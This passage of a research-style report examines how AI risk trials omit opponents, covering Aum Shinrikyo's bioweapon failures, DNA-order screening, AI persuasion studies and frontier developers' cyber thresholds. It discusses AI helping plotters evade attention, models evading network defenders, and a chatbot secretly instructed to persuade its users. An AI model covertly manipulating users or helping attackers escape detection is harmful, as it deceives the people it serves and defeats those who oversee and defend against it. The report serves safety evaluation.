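The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives some idea of how well these barriers work against a determined group. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive non-state programme discovered so far. Researchers learned much of what they know from interviews with leading members, some on death row, which NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes.

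Aum set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, members sprayed what they believed was a deadly toxin from trucks near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and US military bases. The spray was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no person was hurt. The police did not raid the cult's main compound until March 1995, two days after its members killed people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon.

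For about five years, a group making and releasing biological agents in the middle of a capital city met almost no effective opposition. It failed because its products didn't work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interviews, blamed a lack of practical skill and said that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). Bleek adds that repeated failure did not deter the cult.

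A trial without opponents would have been a fairly realistic model of Aum's situation, because little would have stood in the group's way if AI had supplied the skill it lacked. That makes the argument about tacit knowledge more important. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue from long laboratory experience that lack of practice is weak protection, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The laboratory trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task at which experts had expected most of them to fail.

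Aum is a single, unusual case, though. It had money, land and many members, and it operated before DNA suppliers screened orders. Investigators learned so much about it because it carried out a mass killing. Groups that the police stopped early, or that gave up when a supplier refused them, left much less of a record. The case shows that a large plot can go unhindered for years, but not how often that happens.

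### Which way the missing barriers push a result

Opponents can only lower an attacker's overall chance of success, unless they blunder. But their effect on uplift depends on whether they stop people with AI more or less often than people without it. The table adds opponents to the earlier hypothetical trial in three ways.

| Whom the opponents stop | Success with AI | Success without AI | Difference | Ratio |
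|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as in a trial | 25% | 10% | 15 points | 2.5 |
| 90% of both groups | 2.5% | 1% | 1.5 points | 2.5 |
| 80% with AI, 90% without | 5% | 1% | 4 points | 5 |
| 96% with AI, 90% without | 1% | 1% | None | 1 |

In the second row, the trial's ratio is correct but its difference is ten times too large. The third row describes an AI system that also helps its user avoid attention. This is a real possibility, since reviewers in Anthropic's September exercise rated Mythos 5.1 as very strong at logistics and "operational tradecraft". In that case, a trial without opponents would understate the ratio by half. In the fourth row, the AI company spots suspicious users and reports them, and the advantage disappears. So a trial that switches off an AI system's safeguards and has no opponents probably overstates the number of extra successes, but its ratio could be too high or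 too low.

Some features of the trials make every success rate too low. Eight weeks is short compared with Aum's five years. If a person has a 5% chance of success in eight weeks, six such periods would give them about a 26% chance, even if they learned nothing from their failures. Participants in the laboratory trial worked for hourly pay and a bonus, and 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. They also had to work alone, whereas a real plotter could recruit a friend with a biology degree. The researchers blocked email and messaging and let participants read online forums but not ask questions on them.

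Participants also had to use the supplies in the inventory, while a real buyer could look for easier products or a less careful seller. In a 2025 account quoted by AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment are making materials "less of a bottleneck". The models may also have been capable of more than they showed. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, estimates that in one of Anthropic's automated comparisons the human experts had 2 to 10 times the resources of the model.

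Screening of DNA orders is the only barrier whose strength has been measured, so it gives a rough idea of how much to correct the trial results. If a plot depends on one order for a sequence like those in the Science study, and the supplier uses the repaired software, screening would cut the chance of success to about 3% of the trial figure. If the plotter finds a supplier that doesn't screen, or doesn't need to order DNA, screening has no effect. The absolute success rate may therefore need no correction, or may need to be divided by as much as 33 or so, before accounting for colleagues, investigators or the plotter's extra time. The trials more likely overstate the danger from an isolated novice, but they may well understate the danger from a patient, well-funded group like Aum.

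### Tests with harmless orders and mock investigations

Testing each barrier separately is more practical than adding opponents to an existing trial, which would require far more people. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 25%, researchers need about 100 people in each group. If opponents stop 90% of the people who would otherwise succeed in each group, the rates fall to 1% and 2.5%, and researchers need about 1,200 people in each group for the same chance of detecting the difference.

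Testers could use harmless orders to test suppliers. A DNA company's managers would add some harmless sequences to the list that their software treats as dangerous, without telling the employees who deal with flagged orders. Volunteers would then order these sequences, and half the volunteers would have an AI system to help them answer the supplier's questions. The testers would record how often the employees asked for proof of identity, refused the order or warned other companies. They would also need to count how many genuine customers the employees turned away. After the company had improved its procedures, a second round would show whether the changes worked, as the second trial in the Science study did for the software. Nothing dangerous would change hands, and the authorities would know about the test in advance.

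Investigators could take part in a tabletop game, in which people talk through a situation instead of acting it out. Anthropic's September exercise was partly a tabletop game, although it was defensive and had no opposing side. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Teams with a plant disease specialist scored only slightly higher than the others, and the best team without one beat a specialist team on every measure.

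A game with an opponent could keep the harmless subject and add a second team, the investigators. The first team would plan a fictional project, with or without AI, and referees would tell the investigators about the traces it would leave, such as an odd purchase, a worried colleague or an alert from an AI company. The investigators would have too few staff to follow up every lead, so they would have to choose whom to question. The planners could change course if they suspected they were being watched. Some rounds should contain only innocent laboratories, so that the investigators cannot assume there is a plot.

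The weakness of such a game is that the referees decide which traces reach the investigators. If the referees assume that every supplier reports every odd purchase, the investigators will look better than they are. Results from the harmless orders could give a realistic reporting rate for suppliers, but the referees would still have to guess how often colleagues report.

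## Persuasion experiments with and without competing messages

Few researchers have added live opponents to persuasion trials, although this would be far easier than adding them to biosecurity trials, because letting a participant hear the other side harms nobody.

When an AI tries to persuade someone, that person can argue back, a rival persuader can respond, and an institution such as a fact-checker or a platform can intervene.

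In most AI persuasion experiments, participants chat with the AI and can argue back, which makes these experiments somewhat less static than a cyber range without defenders. But a participant is a weak substitute for a rival persuader, because participants usually know less about the subject than the AI does and have no particular reason to check its claims.

### What one conversation does

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gave participants the most opportunity to resist persuasion of any of the main experiments. In the study, 900 people held 600 ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly chose which side each participant defended and whether the opponent was a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal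 details. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, so participants had to answer the other side's arguments.

When GPT-4 had personal details about the people it debated, it moved them 0.36 points further towards its side on a 1-to-5 scale than human opponents did, or 9% of the scale's range (95% confidence interval 3% to 15%). This was partly because the other debates tended to harden people's commitment to their assigned side. The researchers first reported that personal details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew this claim after finding a calculation error (p = 0.07, not 0.04).

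Lin, Czarnek and colleagues applied the method to real elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, which Nature published in December 2025. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), they randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that promoted one side or the other and measured changes in opinions and voting intentions. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, while one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward him. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports an average shift of about ten points in Canada and Poland.

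These are points on a 100-point scale, not percentages of voters who changed sides. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* notes that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. The effects may have been smaller in the United States because voters there had already heard years of argument about both candidates. If so, the rival campaigns had weakened the chatbots' effect before the experiment began.

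*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, tested which features make an AI persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average set-up moved people 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points. Using people's personal details added less than half a point.

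The models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30% of these claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The experiment did not include a well-informed rival who could have attacked the inaccurate claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance and could earn large bonuses. They moved people 8.3 points, compared with 12.9 for AI. The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, another sign that the target alone is a weak opponent.

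The AI and the debaters persuaded different people and never answered each other, so the study compares how persuasive each was when unopposed. It does not show which would win if both spoke to the same voter.

| Experiment | Comparison | Immediate effect | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal details | Human opponent | About 9 points | Not measured |
| Nature voter study | Views before and after, with chatbots for each side | 2.3 to 3.9 points in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third, weeks later |
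| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points | 36–42% after one month (GPT-4o only) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI and human experts | Neutral conversation | 12.9 points for AI | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The figure for how much of the effect lasted in the voter study comes from *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025). Persuasive effects fade to different degrees in different studies. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments on attitudes to the Ukraine war and immigration policy. In the first, AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted for a month.

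Researchers also disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or personalised messages over a generic one. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports shifts of about 2.5 to 4 points in a similar study.

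The comparison between chatbots and ordinary campaigning is less disputed. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that chatbots persuaded more than standard campaign advertisements, though exposure to both was mandatory.

### When opposing messages cancel

Political scientists faced the same problem in early experiments on framing, which means choosing which aspect of an issue to emphasise. Most of these experiments gave each participant a single message. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, gave some people one message and others two opposing ones. The messages were about a plan to limit urban growth and an extremist group's wish to hold a rally. To find out which arguments were strong, the researchers had first asked other people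 to rate them.

Two strong opposing arguments roughly cancelled out, leaving people close to the views their own values would suggest. When people heard a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other, their views moved toward the strong argument's side, and the weak argument sometimes pushed them slightly away from its own side. An argument's strength affected people's views much more than repetition did.

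The order of the messages matters when time passes between them. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people followed the most recent message because the earlier one had faded. When the researchers encouraged people to form a judgement as they read, the first message influenced them for longer. A conversation with an AI may have a similar effect, since it makes people state and defend a view. If so, an opposing message that arrives weeks later would be less effective against a chatbot than against a leaflet.

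These findings suggest that an AI's 10-point effect could shrink to almost nothing against an equally strong AI that speaks at the same time, and that some of it would remain against a weaker opponent. If effects added up, the AI that moved people 12.9 points would still move them a net 4.6 points against a debater who moved them 8.3 points the other way. But nobody has checked whether the effects of AI conversations add up, and a debater who could see the AI's claims might spend the time rebutting them.

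In field experiments on real campaigns, voters also hear from the other side without researchers having to arrange it. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes changed minds, but the change usually faded before the vote.

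*The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments in which the researchers made sure that people saw the advertisements. The advertisements moved opinions of candidates by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over one percentage point. Low exposure therefore can't be the only reason that campaign effects are small.

These experiments measure the effect of one more visit or leaflet while both sides keep campaigning, so an average effect of zero does not mean that a campaign could safely stop. If two strong campaigns cancel each other out, either would probably lose support by stopping.

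### AI persuaders that meet a reply

Very few experiments give an AI persuader a real opponent. There seems to be no published test in which two AI systems try to win over the same voter on a political question.

The closest study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), which concerns facts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about science and technology, such as whether supersonic passenger flight ever became a real business. Each copy spoke three times and could respond to what the other had said in earlier rounds. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading the exchange to 57.6% after.

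In another condition, a single AI argued for one answer while the judge questioned it, and accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference well within chance. The lone AI may still have been persuasive. Carro and colleagues had it argue for both true and false answers, so it could have changed many judges' minds in each direction without affecting average accuracy. The final scores in the two conditions differ by only about nine points, much less than the gains do, because judges in the debate condition started from a lower score.

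Experimenters can more easily warn participants about a persuader than supply a competing one. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they told some participants that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in participants' views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37 to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference.

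A warning can also make people less receptive to accurate information. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes a study of 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists against participants' misconceptions. The strongest warning about political bias in AI reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 28%. A campaign that wanted voters to ignore an AI fact-checker could use the same tactic.

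Warnings do not always make AI less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which AI argued against conspiracy theories. Among people who knew that the AI would try to persuade them, belief in the theories fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than among people who didn't know. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to weaken it either. Perhaps suspicion of the speaker's motives matters more for political opinions than for claims that people can judge by evidence.

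Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in the voter study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so halving that study's effects to account for a warning would probably count some of their resistance twice.

The strongest result for a counter-message comes from a correction that researchers gave for ethical reasons. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for the theory, and belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, below its starting level. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

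This correction came within minutes, reached every participant, addressed the exact claims each had heard, and was the last message they received. A newspaper's fact-check has none of these advantages. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because the researchers had just told them they had been fooled. The experiment suggests that AI-induced beliefs are not unusually hard to correct, but an ordinary correction would probably achieve less than this one did.

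AI corrections may also work while rumours are still spreading. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs compared with an unrelated chat or a fixed fact sheet. Participants could also encounter rumours outside the experiment, so the AI was competing with messages that the researchers did not control.

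| Experiment | Does the target argue back? | Does a rival answer? | Does an institution step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Yes, from an assigned side | No | No |
| Nature voter study | Yes | No | No, but people knew the AI's purpose |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | Yes | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI and human experts | Yes | No | No |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | No, the judge only reads | Yes, another AI | No |
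| Orchinik and Rand | Yes | No | Warning beforehand |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Yes | No | Warning beforehand |
| Costello and colleagues | Yes | No | Correction afterwards |

None of these experiments includes a platform that removes messages or limits their spread. The AI persuader also cannot respond to a correction, so even the experiments that include an institution test only a single exchange.

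### When people can choose what to talk about

A target can also resist persuasion by avoiding the conversation. Paid experiments remove this option because participants have to discuss politics to earn their money.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much this matters. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of these participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

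Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion had an uncertain effect of 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation had an effect of 21 points.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

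The hidden effect was only a tenth of the open one. Limited exposure would explain a drop to about half, because the secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. People who received hidden persuasion therefore moved about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. One likely reason is that the hidden messages were short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Fading probably contributed too, since the effect appeared larger among people who had discussed a suitable topic within the last day, though these people were not a random group.

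Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They did not use it less during the study, but the researchers paid them for at least ten conversations a week. A company that pushed users harder might persuade each one more but also lose more of them.

The chatbot faced no organised opposition, and few politicians were arguing about basic income at the time. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. But they gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions, and a developer could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions.

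### Reducing a ten-point effect

A rough calculation shows how much each missing condition could change a result. Suppose a paid study finds that one conversation moves people 10 points. The average effect on the whole electorate is then

The overall effect is 10 points multiplied by the share of people who have the conversation, the share of the effect that lasts, and the share that remains after replies. To calculate that last share, multiply the share of people who hear a reply by the share of the effect the reply removes, then subtract the result from 1.

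If 20% of voters would start such a conversation and continue it for as long as the study's participants did, the average effect over all voters is 2 points. If the election is a month away and 40% of the effect lasts, as in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 0.8 points remain. Suppose half the people who had the conversation later hear an equally strong reply that cancels the remaining effect on them. The final effect is then 0.4 points, a twenty-fifth of the original.

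The 20% share is a guess. Velez and colleagues cite data from Anthropic showing that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. If each conversation were independent, someone who had 80 conversations over eight weeks would have about a 34% chance of discussing that subject at least once. The true share of people who do is probably lower, because a few people who like politics will account for many of these conversations. Most people who have these conversations also won't want a long argument.

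The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Average effect on all voters |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.4 points |
| 5% of voters have the conversation | 0.1 points |
| 60% have it | 1.2 points |
| The election is 5 to 10 months away and 15% of the effect lasts | 0.15 points |
| The conversation takes place just before the vote, so nothing fades | 1 point |
| Nobody hears a reply | 0.8 points |
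| The reply works as well as the correction in Costello and colleagues' first study | 0.2 points |

The reply halves the effect, while people's choice not to talk cuts it to a fifth. In cyber tests, the missing defender is probably the main reason results are too high, but in persuasion tests the captive audience may well matter more. That conclusion depends on the assumption about how many people hear a reply, which is much less well supported than the figures for fading.

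If 60% of voters had the conversation just before the vote and nobody heard a reply, the effect would be 6 points. Those conditions seem unlikely in a national election, but less so in a referendum on an obscure subject.

The factors also affect one another. People who choose to discuss politics tend to have firmer opinions, so the conversation might move them less than 10 points, and they are probably more likely to hear the other side. Both would reduce the total. The total also measures changes in attitude, and far fewer people might change their vote. However, a 0.4-point change in vote share would change the gap between two candidates by 0.8 points, enough to decide a very close election.

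### Why one-off experiments could understate the effect

The effects of repeated conversations could add up. If a conversation moved a person by 10 points every month, and 40% of the accumulated effect survived each month, about 6.7 points would eventually remain just before each new conversation, compared with 4 points a month after a single conversation. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which is doubtful.

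So far, the evidence for such a build-up is weak. Velez and colleagues did not find that the effect clearly grew from week to week. Users in the top third for openings in their earlier conversations received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those in the bottom third, but were not persuaded more. However, these messages were brief mentions, and nobody has tested months of full conversations on one subject.

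A small part of the effect may last much longer than a month. If 60% disappeared every month, only 1% would remain after five months. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% remained after five to ten months, so the part that survives the first few weeks seems to fade slowly. Their AI also persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did. Those donations would have mattered even if the attitudes behind them had faded the next day.

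Most of these experiments also leave out personal relationships, since participants talked to an unfamiliar AI only once. Friends' messages can be unusually effective, and somebody who has confided in a chatbot for a year might trust it in a similar way. Users of the chatbot built by Velez and colleagues came to trust it a little more over the first four weeks. Hidden persuasion had a larger effect on those who trusted it (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance, and four weeks of paid use is very different from a close attachment.

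A conversation may also change how people respond to what they hear next. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) had people talk to a chatbot before an online discussion with other people. Those whose chatbot had disagreed with them shifted their views more during the discussion. A survey taken straight after the chatbot conversation would not have measured this shift.

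If both campaigns have equally good AI, their efforts may largely cancel out, as strong opposing arguments did in Chong and Druckman's experiments. If only one has it, the other could be left without an effective reply, since AI moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Even if everyone can use the models, the companies that build them could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

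Finally, a reply helps only the people who hear it, and conversations with chatbots are private. A rival campaign can watch a television advertisement and answer it the next day, but it can't see what an AI told a particular voter. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly send chatbots the same questions and look for answers that have become more political. This could expose a company that had changed its chatbot's instructions for everyone. It would work less well against a campaign that contacts selected voters with its own chatbot, because auditors would first have to discover the chatbot.

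## How risk assessments allow for the missing opponent

A persuasion researcher can turn a ten-point effect into a forecast for a whole electorate by multiplying it by a few rough factors. AI developers seldom publish such calculations for their own test results. They compare the results with a threshold they wrote beforehand, so the absence of an opponent affects a model's rating only if someone allows for it when writing or applying the threshold.

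### What "Critical" requires

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the tests and safeguards behind the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, in a decision quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It gave the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if, told only the broad goal, it can work out a new way of attacking "hardened targets" and carry out the whole attack itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats both conditions almost word for word.

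"Hardened" describes preventive controls, and neither condition mentions monitoring, detection or response. A model can therefore qualify on a network that nobody is watching, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. Thesis9 reports that the AI Security Institute thinks its results support the rating, particularly on the second condition.

For the first condition, leaving out the defender is mostly reasonable, because an attacker develops an exploit on a private copy of the software, where no security team can see the work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra this way, with experts who supervised but could not offer ideas. The model broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within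 12 hours. An attacker faces opponents later, when the software's maker fixes the flaw or a victim notices the attack. The tests are therefore good evidence of the capability but much weaker evidence of the harm it would cause.

"Hardened" is also a matter of degree. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and judged that it could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI still rated the model Critical, partly because of tests by its own experts. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were more hardened than the browser and operating system OpenAI used, but the criterion does not specify how hardened a target must be.

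The rating is only one stage of the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the leadership. The group can take defenders into account at this stage. For Astra, OpenAI considered three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions of dollars. It asked whether the model would reduce the skill, time or money needed for each, including the effort of sustaining an intrusion. That effort depends heavily on the defenders trying to end the intrusion, but OpenAI's account of these scenarios gives no success rate against a security team.

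OpenAI uses adaptive opponents when it tests its safeguards. Automated attackers probe the model and change tactics based on its answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. The company therefore tests the model's ability to attack with no opponent present but tests its safeguards against an active one, and both choices err towards caution.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind word their thresholds

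Anthropic's example of "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" comes closer to requiring an opponent, because how hard an intrusion is to detect depends on the efforts made to detect it. A test on a range without monitoring cannot show whether a model meets this description.

Google DeepMind has instead defined its cyber threshold by the model's effect on attackers. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework referred to "cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more" for high-impact attacks. The September 2025 version bases the threshold on whether the model's help would add enough expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many attacks defenders stop, so anyone applying this threshold has to assume something about defenders, even if they assume there are none.

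Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below the critical one, so a strong result in a static environment is a reason to look more closely before deciding how dangerous a model is. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber uplift in 2025, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level.

Whether a model meets a risk threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. Suppose a model breaks into every unwatched network but only 7% of well-guarded ones. It can attack hardened targets, so it meets OpenAI's second condition. It may not meet Anthropic's description, because defenders caught it so often. Whether it meets Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how many attackers would use it and which networks they would choose.

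### The static score as a worst case

The simplest way to allow for the missing opponent is to assume that defenders will stop nothing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating only on 1 September, so for more than three weeks it acted on what the model might be able to do.

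Treating the static score as a worst case requires no data on defenders. It also makes it harder for a developer with a commercial interest in a lower estimate to argue for one. But the score is a worst case only for a single attempt, by an attacker with the same tools and budget, on the same network. It sets no upper limit on harm, because real attackers can choose weaker networks and try thousands of them.

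The static score also does not distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models have a perfect score and the same rating, which is the highest on OpenAI's scale. If the newer model is better at staying hidden, it may need tighter restrictions, but OpenAI cannot tell from the static score whether it is better.

### Discounting by expert judgement

A second approach is to ask experts how far the score would fall on a defended network. The nine cyber risk models by Murray and colleagues rely on similar judgements. Experts estimated what AI models' scores on two security benchmarks implied for real attacks. The researchers combined these estimates in a simulation that carried the experts' uncertainty through to the result.

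Experts can draw on knowledge that no benchmark contains, such as how long a bank's security team usually takes to investigate an alert. But their record of forecasting AI is poor, with errors in both directions. Before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the panel greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. In cybersecurity, Thesis9 reports that the AI Security Institute has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year. Without tests against professional defenders to correct such errors, cyber experts largely extrapolate their discounts from human attackers.

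An average can also hide an important disagreement. If half of a panel believes 10% of attacks would get past a good security team and the other half believes 60%, the average is 35%, which nobody on the panel believes. A developer would learn more by checking whether it would make the same decision at 10% and at 60%.

One recent result could inform such a discount. On Irregular's short, self-contained tasks, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its rate in evasion was 52%, up from 51%. If the same is true on real networks, newer models are getting better at breaking in but not at hiding, and tests without defenders overstate their progress. But the set of tasks is too small to rule out a moderate improvement in evasion.

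### Modelling the attack phase by phase

The third approach divides the attack into phases and estimates the success of each one separately for different kinds of target. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) provides a way to choose the phases. The researchers studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, selected seven typical patterns of attack and looked for the phases that had held attackers back because of the resources they required. A model that removes the most demanding phase could make the whole attack worthwhile, but making an already easy phase easier changes little.

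The estimates below are invented. They describe an AI system that tries to steal a company's records.

| Phase | Nobody watching | Team in office hours | Team around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Gain administrative control | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Reach the records | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Copy them out | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Whole attack | 73% | 41% | 7% |

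As in the step model, the chance for the whole attack is the product of the column. A static test would report 73%.

The size of the correction depends on which companies the attacker targets. Suppose half of all companies have nobody watching for attacks, 35% have a team watching during office hours and 15% have one watching around the clock. An attacker who picks companies at random succeeds about 52% of the time (0.50 × 73% + 0.35 × 41% + 0.15 × 7%), so the correction removes less than a third of the static score of 73%. An attacker who must rob one particular bank that is watched around the clock succeeds 7% of the time, so the correction removes nine tenths. An attacker who can recognise unwatched companies can target only those and succeed 73% of the time, so the static score needs no correction.

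Small errors in the estimates compound. If each figure in the last column is 10 percentage points too low, the true chance of success against a round-the-clock team is about 14%. If each is 10 points too high, it is about 3%. An assessor could easily make errors of this size, because there is least evidence on the phases that a defender influences most. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks for each stage of an attack and found "very limited" coverage from delivery through to control of the victim's machines. Cyber ranges have since tested more of those stages, but mostly without a defender responding.

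Estimating costs instead of success rates avoids part of the problem. Thesis9 gives the median computing cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy as about $168. If a human team would charge $20,000 for the same attack and is equally likely to succeed, the AI system reduces the cost about 119-fold. If a security team stopped four in five attacks of either kind, each success would cost five times as much, but the reduction would still be about 119-fold. If the AI system were easier to detect and succeeded only a fifth as often as the human team, the reduction would be about 24-fold, still more than the tenfold reduction in Google DeepMind's earlier threshold.

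That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because attackers pay for more than computing. If every attempt also uses up $2,000 worth of servers and stolen accounts, the human attack costs $22,000 and the AI attack $2,168. The cost then falls only about tenfold, and any extra noise makes the reduction smaller. Before using costs to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, an assessor would need to know what attackers lose when a defender throws them out.

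### Whether to act on undefended results

The first argument for precaution is that some likely targets are poorly defended. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that AI's ability to find and exploit flaws was likely to have most effect on weakly defended targets, such as small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers may not have thought these targets worth the effort before, but automation reduces that effort. A test without defenders is a fair test of an attack on a water company where nobody monitors the network.

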